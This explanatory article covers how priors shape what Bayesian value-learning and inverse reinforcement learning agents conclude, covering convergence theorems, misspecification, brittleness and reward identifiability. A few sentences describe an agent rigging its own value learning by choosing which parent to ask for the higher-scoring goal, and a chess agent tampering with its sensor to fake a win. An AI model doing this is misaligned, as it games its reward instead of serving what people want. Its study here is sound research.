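# How the choice of prior shapes what a value-learning agent concludes

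## What is a value-learning agent, and where does its prior enter?

A value-learning agent is an AI system that starts out unsure which goal it should serve and learns about that goal from evidence, chiefly what people do and say. Its designers supply a range of candidate goals, an initial degree of belief in each, and a rule for revising those beliefs. The initial degrees of belief are the agent's prior. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such agents as a way to pursue goals that nobody has managed to specify precisely. Many human goals fit this description, including the example in Everitt and Hutter (2016), *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, of making humans happy, which is easy to say but very hard to turn into a formula that a machine could evaluate.

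Two value-learning agents can watch the same people for the same length of time and still disagree because they started from different priors. Whether more observation would resolve the disagreement depends on details that require a few terms to explain.

### The decision problem

Most work in this area models the observed person's choices as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. A state is a situation the person can be in, and an action is something the person can do there. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward function assigns each state or action a number that represents how much the person wants it. The modeller chooses the scale of the states and actions. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook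 on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto count as actions both the voltage sent to a robot's motor and the decision whether to have lunch.

A commuter on a grey morning with a 30 per cent chance of rain can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Carrying the umbrella loses her 1 point of reward, arriving wet loses her 5, and nothing else affects her reward. Her policy is the rule for what she does in each situation, such as "take the umbrella whenever the sky is grey". The action value, written Q(s, a; R), is the total reward she can expect under reward function R if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Over longer periods, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less, but a trip to work is too short for that to matter. Taking the umbrella has a value of −1 and leaving it has a value of 0.3 × −5 = −1.5, so she does better to take it.

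Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as one in which the learner observes behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it.

### From choices to beliefs about rewards

The Bayesian version of IRL keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and revises all of them with Bayes' rule. For two candidates R₁ and R₂ and some observed behaviour D, the rule in its odds form reads:

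P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂) × P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)

The left side is the posterior odds, the agent's relative belief after the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each candidate made the observed behaviour. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. Each observation raises or lowers the log odds by a certain amount, and the prior sets their starting value in the same unit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

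The rule needs a likelihood, and a reward function alone does not provide one. It says what a person wants, and someone still has to say how wanting turns into doing. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, filled the gap with an assumption that people in the field now call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; R))

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions. The coefficient β measures how reliably she does so. When β is near zero her choices are close to random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action. The commuter's two options differ in value by 0.5, so with β = 2.2 she takes the umbrella on 75 per cent of such mornings. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person tries to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. The second assumption lets the agent treat each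 choice as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the likelihoods together.

They defended the exponential form mainly because it fits these assumptions and is easy to reason with, which is a modest defence for a formula on which so much depends. Even so, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) call it the standard model in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses the same formula.

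### From beliefs to actions

IRL by itself only yields beliefs. Dewey's proposal was a rule for acting on them. At each step the agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h runs over complete histories of what the agent might do and observe from beginning to end, and U runs over a pool of utility functions, which do the job of reward functions but score a whole history at once. To evaluate an action, the agent considers the histories that might follow it. For each history, it averages the scores that the utility functions give it, weighting each score by the probability of that utility function given the evidence in that same history. It then averages the results over histories.

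The weights P(U | h) depend on what the agent would have learnt by the end, so under the formula it can be worthwhile to ask a question now and act on the answer later. But the formula does not specify those weights. Everitt and Hutter compare several designs and list the weights as what the designer of a value learner has to specify. Any such specification includes a prior over utility functions.

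### Three places where prior belief enters

The most visible prior is the one over rewards, P(R). It may be explicit, like the normal distribution that *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* places on its reward weights. It may also be implicit. Many IRL systems build the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance from the next car, and Arora and Doshi point out that prior knowledge enters through the choice of those features. A reward that no combination of the features can express has a prior probability of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

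Prior beliefs also enter through the behaviour model, the assumed link from what people want to what they do. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) gave their learner one prior over rewards and another over policies given each reward. In practice, they put a probability distribution on β, which Ramachandran and Amir had treated as a fixed parameter. They criticised the earlier paper for combining reward and policy in a single exponential term, and thought this "ad hoc choice" was probably its weakest point. The value of β affects how strong a preference the learner infers from the same behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes her umbrella three mornings in four. The learner infers that the umbrella is better for her by half a point if β is 2.2, but by a whole point if β is 1.1.

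The agent's beliefs about the environment also affect what it concludes about a person's wishes. If the chance of rain were 20 per cent, the commuter would lose 1 point on average by leaving the umbrella at home, the same as by carrying it. The reward function that predicted an umbrella on three mornings in four would then predict one on two in four. An agent that is wrong about the weather she faces will therefore misread her wishes. IRL papers often assume that the learner knows the transition function, but a designer can put a prior on it too, as is common in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes an online shop that starts by assuming that a customer who has bought one brand will probably want more of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further and describes a universal agent that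 gives positive prior weight to every environment in a countable class.

Beliefs about the environment can determine whether an answer counts as evidence about values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who is torn between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt whatever career the first parent they ask recommends. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 points, compared with 1 for medicine. If the child's prior is split evenly between a world where both parents would say "banker" and one where both would say "doctor", asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. But if the child is certain that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the same learning rule lets the child pick the career by picking the parent, and an agent that wants a high score will ask the mother.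 Armstrong and colleagues remark that under this second prior the procedure is not really learning.

The agent's separate beliefs must also be consistent with each other. Everitt and Hutter give their agent one distribution, B, over what will happen and what rewards it will observe, and another, C, over which utility function is the true one. A chess-playing agent that does not yet know which positions are wins can still be nearly certain, under B, that tampering with its sensor would produce the signal for a win. It has no such certainty under C, because tampering with the sensor does not improve the position on the board. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions for which B and C assign every reward the same probability, which rules out the tampering.

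### What the agent "concludes"

A value-learning agent's conclusion can be either the posterior over reward functions or a single reward function chosen to represent it. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several ways to choose one. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, the median minimises the expected absolute error, and the MAP estimate is the reward function at which the posterior is highest. They say the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning typically has several peaks, in which case the MAP estimate may represent the rest of the distribution badly. Two people can therefore get different reward functions from the same posterior without disagreeing about the prior.

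"Concludes" can also refer to a prediction, such as the probability that the commuter takes her umbrella tomorrow, or to what the agent itself does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if the agent must commit to one policy and will learn nothing more, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. The spread of the posterior around that mean doesn't affect this choice, but it does matter for an agent of Dewey's kind, which can still gather evidence.

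Predicting a goal and acting on the prediction are also different skills in working systems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person build a house in Minecraft without being shown the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant's prior comes from a collection of example houses. A standard learning algorithm, which had to learn prediction and action together, built none of the house in the algorithm's basic form and about 7 per cent in an improved version. The team's own method trains a network to predict rewards and human actions, then plans with those predictions. It built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated human needed about 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

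### Thirteen mornings, or never

Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for not trusting a single inferred reward function. Demonstrations are limited, and even with unlimited demonstrations, several reward functions may explain the behaviour equally well. The prior plays a very different role in each case. Here are three hypotheses about the commuter, all with β = 2.2 and a 30 per cent chance of rain.

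| Hypothesis | Cost of carrying | Cost of getting wet | Value of taking | Value of leaving | Chance she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| R₂ | 2 | 5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| R₃ | 2.5 | 10 | −2.5 | −3 | 0.75 |

Each morning with an umbrella multiplies the odds of R₁ over R₂ by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which adds 1.10 nats to the log odds, and each morning without one divides the odds by 3, which subtracts 1.10 nats. If R₁ is true, she takes the umbrella three mornings in four, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.55 nats a morning.

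If the agent's prior is 1000 to 1 against the truth, it starts with a handicap of 6.9 nats, which takes about 13 mornings on average to overcome. A prior of a million to one against is a handicap of 13.8 nats and takes about 25 mornings. Making the prior odds a thousand times worse therefore adds less than two weeks. These mornings only bring the agent to even odds; to become as confident of R₁ as it once was of R₂, it needs the same number again. The calculation also assumes that each morning provides new evidence. If she decided once, in October, and has taken the umbrella out of habit ever since, 25 mornings provide much less evidence than 25 separate choices would.

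Her behaviour on these mornings cannot distinguish R₁ from R₃. Under R₃, she hates umbrellas but hates getting wet even more, and the two dislikes balance so that she behaves exactly as she would under R₁. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the prior alone sets the odds between the two hypotheses, whether the agent observes thirteen mornings or thirteen million. The agent's predictions do not suffer, since it expects an umbrella with probability 0.75 under either hypothesis.

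Whether the prior also affects what the agent does depends on its options. If it can only hand her the umbrella or not, it should hand it over, because that scores higher under both hypotheses. But suppose it can also order a taxi, which keeps her dry without an umbrella and scores −2 under either hypothesis. Handing her the umbrella scores −1 under R₁ and −2.5 under R₃, so the taxi is worse under R₁ and better under R₃. An agent that acts on the mean reward orders the taxi once its probability for R₃ exceeds two thirds. More mornings like these don't change that probability, so an agent that began at 60 per cent never orders the taxi, while one that began at 70 per cent always does.

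On a morning with a 10 per cent chance of rain, R₁ predicts an umbrella one time in four and R₃ one time in 28, so observing such a morning would start to shift the odds between them again.

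## When does evidence overwhelm the prior, and when does it fail to?

Watching the commuter for a couple of weeks can correct a badly mistaken prior, and statisticians have proved far more general results of this kind. Diaconis and Freedman observed in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that Bayesians usually argue from these results that the data will swamp the prior. But the theorems hold only under certain conditions, and a value learner can violate all of them.

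### Two observers who come to agree

In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins asked whether two observers with different priors, who see the same evidence, end up making the same forecasts. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the observers give to every possible stream of observations. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event. This gap is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. Blackwell and Dubins proved that

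if P(A) > 0 for every event A with Q(A) > 0, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

If P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, a condition called absolute continuity, the observer who holds Q can be sure that the two sets of forecasts will merge.

The theorem also implies that the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if its prior gives the real process behind the evidence any weight above zero. Let Q be that process, w its prior weight and P the agent's beliefs. Then P(A) is at least w × Q(A) for every event A, so the theorem's condition holds. A smaller w slows convergence but does not prevent it. The theorem guarantees only that forecasts converge, so it does not help the agent tell R₁ from R₃, which predict the same behaviour.

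QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two observers of a simulated coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The sceptic initially puts the probability of heads at 1/9 and the optimist at 8/9, and each prior carries the weight of nine earlier flips. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only 7/609, or about one percentage point. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree about questions such as whether the long-run share of heads exceeds 64 per cent. The lecture approximates dₙ as 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

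Without absolute continuity, merging can fail completely. If one observer is certain that the coin's bias is 0.3 and the other is certain that it is 0.7, dₙ stays at 1 forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar converse, due to Kalai and Lehrer, for learning agents.

The theorem does not apply to QuantEcon's coin, because both observers spread their belief smoothly over all possible biases and so each gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. Theorems about parameters explain their agreement instead.

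### Finding the true parameter

Suppose that a fixed parameter θ, such as the coin's bias, generates independent observations, and that different values of θ give the observations different probabilities. In 1949 Doob proved that, for every neighbourhood U of the true value,

P(θ in U | first n observations) → 1.

*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives a full modern statement of Doob's theorem, which requires little beyond this separation of hypotheses and some technical regularity. But the theorem allows exceptions, because it guarantees convergence only on a set of true values that has prior probability 1, as *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) acknowledges. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes this as a major drawback, since the theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular value is an exception.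 For example, an agent that is certain the commuter takes her umbrella on 20 per cent of grey mornings satisfies the theorem, even though every other frequency is an exception.

Doob's result therefore guarantees only that, according to its own prior, the agent will almost surely learn the truth. A designer wants to know whether it will learn the truth about this particular commuter, and Schwartz's 1965 theorem is more useful for that. It requires a prior that puts positive weight close to that truth, and statistical tests that can tell that truth from distant alternatives. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), the theorem is the basis for many modern consistency results.

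The Bernstein-von Mises theorem goes further and gives the shape of the posterior. It applies to smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, when the prior density is positive around the truth. For a coin with true bias θ* that has shown k heads in n flips, the posterior approaches a normal distribution:

θ | data ≈ N(k/n, θ*(1 − θ*)/n)

The prior does not appear in the formula, and QuantEcon's coin example shows why. After 600 flips, each observer's posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, while their different priors leave the two centres only 0.0115 apart. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the gap between the centres in proportion to 1/n, so the effect of the prior becomes small even compared with the remaining uncertainty.

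In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proved versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness assumptions, for cases where the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior are both concave. The likelihood for Boltzmann-rational choices between immediate rewards is log-concave if β is fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Evidence overwhelms the prior only if the agent gives some prior weight to the truth or to every region around it, its hypotheses predict different observations, and its model contains the truth. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains in general terms why data cannot separate hypotheses like R₁ and R₃.

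### Nearly certain and wrong

Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses about the commuter on grey mornings: either she takes her umbrella 20 per cent of the time, or she takes it 90 per cent of the time. In fact she takes it half the time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far each hypothesis q is from the true distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

This is the average number of nats of evidence per observation that favour the truth over q. Here the values are

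D(0.5 ‖ 0.2) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223

D(0.5 ‖ 0.9) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511

The truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, so it can only compare the two with each other. The 20 per cent hypothesis gains an average of 0.511 − 0.223 = 0.288 nats a morning. After 100 mornings its average lead is 28.8 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 3 × 10¹² to 1. A prior of 1000 to 1 in favour of the 90 per cent hypothesis would delay this by only about 24 mornings. With equal priors, the agent would lean towards 90 per cent after 100 mornings only if she took the umbrella at least 59 times, which has about a 4 per cent chance of happening.

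The evidence has overwhelmed the prior, but the agent is now almost certain of something false. It expects her to take an umbrella one morning in five, even though it sees her take one every other morning.

When no hypothesis is true, Bayesian inference learns about the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces this general result to work by Berk in 1966 and to later authors. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for models with infinitely many parameters. They require the prior to put enough weight near the closest hypothesis and limit how complex the model can be.

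A wrong model can be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors in a regression can still recover the right regression curve, which is usually what people want. But a value learner has to recover the reward function. If its model of how people choose is wrong, the hypothesis that best predicts a person's behaviour may not contain their real reward.

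The agent's confidence can be wrong too. If the model is correct, then by the Bernstein-von Mises theorem a 95 per cent posterior interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of large samples. Jewson explains that if the model is misspecified, the posterior is still approximately normal, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between samples.

An agent behaves more strangely when two wrong hypotheses fit equally well. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8. If the commuter takes an umbrella with probability one half each morning, each morning with an umbrella multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4 and each morning without one divides them by 4. Neither hypothesis gains on average, so the log odds follow a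 random walk. If the agent starts at even odds, a split of 55 to 45 after 100 mornings gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is about 37 per cent. The walk always returns to even odds eventually, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

Misspecification slows learning even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth. If the commuter takes her umbrella 60 per cent of the time, the agent will eventually settle on 0.8, but after 50 mornings there is about a 10 per cent chance that 0.2 fits the data at least as well. If the true rate were 0.8, that chance would be about two in a million.

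### Priors that allow the truth and never find it

Diaconis and Freedman report that when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, Bayesian estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth, as long as the prior does not exclude it. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the estimates can fail to converge to the truth even when the prior does not exclude it.

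Suppose the agent is learning an unknown distribution over the positive integers, and the true one is geometric with parameter 1/4. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this truth, but whose posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, so more data makes the agent more confident of the wrong answer. These neighbourhoods are defined weakly, so two distributions can count as close even if one gives rare large numbers far too little probability. Schwartz's theorem rules out this failure for any prior that gives positive weight to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, so Freedman's prior must give zero weight to at least one of them.

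Diaconis and Freedman summarise the Bayesian reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They answered with an example built from a prior that another statistician, Dalal, had proposed for practical use. The goal is to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when the error distribution is unknown. The centre has a normal prior, and the error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading belief over whole distributions. This Dirichlet prior is built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution and made symmetric.

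For certain error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never settles on the true centre, 0. With a large sample, it is near some number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. This happens because, with this prior, the agent calculates almost as if the errors came from a Cauchy distribution. If the errors are nearly always close to +2 or −2, a Cauchy curve fits the data best when its centre is near +1.73 or −1.73. Random variation in the sample determines which of the two fits better. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would settle on the true centre.

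Freedman proved that, in a topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a truth are inconsistent. By Doob's theorem, the prior itself gives these failures probability zero. The two results are compatible because they use different meanings of "most". Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone who really holds a sharp prior can ignore an event to which it gives probability zero. But they warn people who have a rough idea about a few quantities and fill in the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience. In high-dimensional problems, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." The warning applies to anyone who designs a prior over human goals.

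A small change to the prior may restore consistency. On the positive integers, Freedman showed how to approximate any prior by one that is consistent for every truth. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman studied a problem in which an outcome depends on an unknown number of yes-or-no features. If the prior for each number of features is normal, the estimates are consistent for every true function. If it is flat, which looks like the more modest choice, they usually are not.

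### When the noise is wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen showed that Bayesian inference can also go badly wrong in ordinary linear regression. In their main experiment, the outcome depends on the first four of 50 candidate predictors, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus random noise. The agent considers models with zero to 50 predictors. In the version where all the agent's assumptions hold, standard Bayesian inference does very well.

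In the corrupted version, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. On heads, the outcome and all the predictors are exactly zero. On tails, the point comes from the same regression as before but with twice the noise variance, so the average variance is still 1/40. The agent wrongly assumes that the noise variance is the same for every point, but its model still contains the right four predictors, their right coefficients and the right average variance. The points at zero lie exactly on the true line, so one might expect them to help.

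In averages over 30 runs, the zero points moved the posterior towards models with far too many predictors, and the squared prediction error over the first 100 observations was about three times the best achievable. The agent recovered with much more data, but took longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Changing the prior rarely helped. When Grünwald and van Ommen replaced a prior that favoured small models with a uniform one, the results were indistinguishable. One standard prior from the regression literature worked well until they increased the share of zero points.

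Their explanation is that a Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, which can fit the data better than any one of them. An average of many overcomplicated regressions can give narrow predictions in some places and wide ones in others, which resembles the real noise better than any single regression in the model can. The average therefore assigns high probability to the data, and Bayes' rule gives the regressions in it high posterior weight, although each describes the relationship poorly. The agent's predictions were good throughout by the logarithmic score, which rates forecasts by the probability they gave to what happened. This is a reason not to treat a value learner's good probability forecasts of behaviour as proof that its posterior over rewards is sound.

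Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. They showed the failure only in simulations. But Grünwald and Langford had already proved, for a more artificial classification problem, that a misspecified Bayesian learner's error can stay above the best achievable error no matter how much data it gets.

The proposed remedy is to weaken the likelihood by raising it to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

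posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well hypotheses drawn one at a time from the current posterior predict the next observation. It keeps the value with the best total score. Because it scores the hypotheses separately, blending bad ones doesn't improve the score. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations on the corrupted data as on the clean data to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

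Tempering prolongs the prior's influence. At η = 0.4, roughly the value SafeBayes selected in one of the experiments, each observation counts for 40 per cent of its usual weight, so overcoming a bad prior takes two and a half times as much data. A fixed η also doesn't change which hypothesis the commuter's agent ends up favouring. After 100 mornings, its average log odds correspond to about 100,000 to 1 instead of 3 × 10¹² to 1, still in favour of the false 20 per cent hypothesis. Jewson reviews a more radical family of methods that replace the log-likelihood with a different measure of fit, often to reduce the influence of outliers. These methods can change which hypothesis the posterior concentrates on, but only among those already on the list.

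### Brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) start with a model and a prior, then allow every alternative whose probability distributions lie within some small distance of the original ones. For continuous data measured finely enough, they prove that the posterior estimates from these alternatives cover the whole range of values possible under the original prior. This is true however small the allowed distance is and however much data there is, so two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

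In the simplest example, the task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation, 0.5. In model A, a parameter θ shifts probability from the left end of the interval to the right end, and all values of θ are equally likely in advance. The posterior estimate is 0.5. Model B is the same except in a tiny gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower unless θ is at least 0.999. Because the gap is so narrow, the two models are almost the same in total variation. But the observation falls in the gap, where it is far more probable if θ is at least 0.999, so model B's estimate is nearly 1.

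One objection is that nobody would choose model B without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out all such analysis. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the theorem gives the most extreme result among all nearby models, and a typical nearby model may hardly change the estimate. They themselves say that such worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

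Another objection is that these models look unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. In response, Owhadi and colleagues limited how much the candidate distributions could differ in the probability they gave to the data. They estimated the probability of a value above 0.75, using priors for which the highest possible estimate before any data was 0.5. If every distribution gives the data the same probability, this upper bound stays at 0.5, but the agent learns nothing. If each can differ from a reference distribution by a factor of 2, the bound rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. Even a tolerance of 10 per cent for each data point raises it to 0.98 after 20 observations. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict, because an agent can learn from data only if its hypotheses give the data different probabilities.

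The choice of distance also matters. A narrow gap has little effect on total variation because it contains little total probability, whereas Kullback-Leibler divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis for giving almost no probability to something that happens. Owhadi and colleagues accept that measuring closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence restores one form of robustness, but point out that another measure of sensitivity still grows without limit as data accumulate. They also say that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that records only "umbrella" or "no umbrella", but it may apply to one that learns from finely measured movements, such as a driver's steering. Owhadi and Scovel remark in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that the problem appears to extend beyond Bayesian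 methods.

### A small weight and a weight of zero

One of the examples in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* also shows how to repair a prior that excludes the truth. Moving a tiny share ε of the prior's weight onto the truth changes the prior by at most ε in total variation, but the posterior then converges to the truth, which was impossible under the original prior.

The designers of the commuter's agent, which had only the 20 and 90 per cent hypotheses, can repair it the same way. Suppose they add the correct hypothesis, 50 per cent, at odds of a million to one against. It gains an average of 0.223 nats a morning on the 20 per cent hypothesis, so it draws level after about 62 mornings. At a trillion to one against, it needs about 124. If the designers leave it out, the agent can never adopt it, however many mornings it observes. Jewson likewise says that, for models with finitely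 many parameters, the prior's influence decreases with sample size, but more data generally cannot fix a misspecified model.

Giving a strange hypothesis a very low weight is therefore much safer than leaving it out, at least when the list of hypotheses is finite. With an infinite list, the details of the weighting matter again, as Freedman's example shows. And designers can only add hypotheses that they have thought of and that their chosen reward features can express.

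The posterior does not reveal such an omission, because the agent with two hypotheses is as confident as one that has found the truth. In this case, comparing the agent's forecasts with the commuter's behaviour would expose the mistake. If she took her umbrella one morning in five, the chance of her taking it on at least 50 of 100 mornings would be about 2 in 100 billion.

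## What happens when behaviour cannot tell two reward functions apart?

Comparing forecasts with behaviour can show that a hypothesis is missing, but it cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that give the same forecasts, such as the commuter's R₁ and R₃. Every reward function has alternatives that fit the same behaviour, and some of them would lead an agent to act very differently once circumstances change.

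### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If every outcome has the same reward, every action is optimal. A learner that assumes people choose optimally can therefore explain any behaviour by supposing that the person doesn't care what happens. The Boltzmann model avoids this because it predicts that a person with a constant reward would choose at random.

Doubling every reward also leaves the best action unchanged. A learner that doesn't know β can't detect the doubling even from a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes, because halving β cancels it exactly.

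Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for states where the episode ends. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The person gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, when the discount has reduced that loss to γΦ(s′). The two cancel. Over a whole journey only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever she does. This change is called potential shaping.

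Suppose the commuter earns 10 points for reaching the office, either directly or via a café. Each leg takes one step and γ is 0.9, so the direct route is worth 10 and the café route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If we then assign the café a potential of 5, she earns 4.5 points for entering it and 10 − 5 = 5 for the leg from there to the office. The café route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The new reward function therefore predicts the same choices, even though it makes her look fond of cafés.

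Potential shaping and positive rescaling preserve the best policy in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other change can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. But a learner usually watches people in one environment, where it cannot detect many other changes either. The step from R₁ to R₃ is an example. Starting from R₁, giving the commuter's home a potential of 1.5 subtracts 1.5 points from everything she can do there. Leaving the umbrella then scores −1.5 if she stays dry and −6.5 if she gets wet, compared with 0 and −10 under R₃. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, both pairs average −3.

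### What a policy reveals

Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the person always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The value of each state under her policy is (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, so action 1 is optimal if and only if

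(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Action 1 must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the standard equations for the value of a policy. Since the condition is linear in the reward function R, any weighted average of two reward functions that satisfy it also satisfies it.

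People who sometimes choose worse actions reveal more, but still not everything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a person who gets a small bonus for keeping her choices varied, which leads to an exponential choice rule much like Boltzmann rationality. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v from states to numbers. They proved that exactly one reward function makes π optimal and v the value of each state:

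R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The policy puts no restriction on v. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward function has 500 entries, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, leaving 100 free. Many IRL methods implicitly pick one solution. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect treats v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person considers only the next reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation from finite problems to general state and action spaces.

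In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked how much uncertainty about a reward function would remain after unlimited evidence of various kinds. A Boltzmann-rational person's policy rules out every change to the reward function except the two that turned R₁ into R₃: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. If the person never errs, their policy cannot rule out any change that keeps the same actions optimal.

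Asking people to compare two stretches of behaviour can reveal more about the reward function, especially if they make mistakes. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational judge prefers the better stretch 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one point, and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by three. The error rate shows how much better one stretch is, while a judge who never errs shows only which is better. If the Boltzmann-rational judge can compare stretches of any length, the comparisons determine every reward except those for transitions that cannot happen. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data.

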